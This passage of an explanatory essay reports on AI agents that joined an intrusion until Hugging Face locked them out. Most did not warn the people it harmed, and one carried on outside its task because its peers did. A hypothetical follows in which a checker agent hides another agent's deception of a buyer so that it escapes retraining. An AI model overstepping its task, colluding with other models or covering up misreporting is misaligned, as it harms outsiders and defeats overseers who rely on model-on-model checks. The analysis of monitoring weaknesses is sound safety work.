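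Whatever its source, this concern did not extend far to the people the intrusion would harm. METR describes one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretenses, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. These cases show that the agents could take outsiders into account. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none alerted anyone. One agent noted that the intrusion was outside its task but continued because its peers were doing it.

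The agents were not stronger than people, and Hugging Face eventually locked them out. But their behavior raises doubts about using AIs to restrain one another. Many safety plans already have one model check another's work, and these plans fail if the models cooperate against the people who rely on them. Cassel and colleagues note that nobody has shown that concern for other models causes this kind of collusion.

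Suppose the dealer has a second agent check the first one's sales. The second agent finds that the first hid the crack from the emigrating buyer, and it knows that the dealer will retrain or replace an agent that cheats. If it cares about the first agent, it has a reason to say nothing. A checker from a different developer might reduce any favoritism between related models, but the buyer would still need it to care more about her safety than about protecting another AI.
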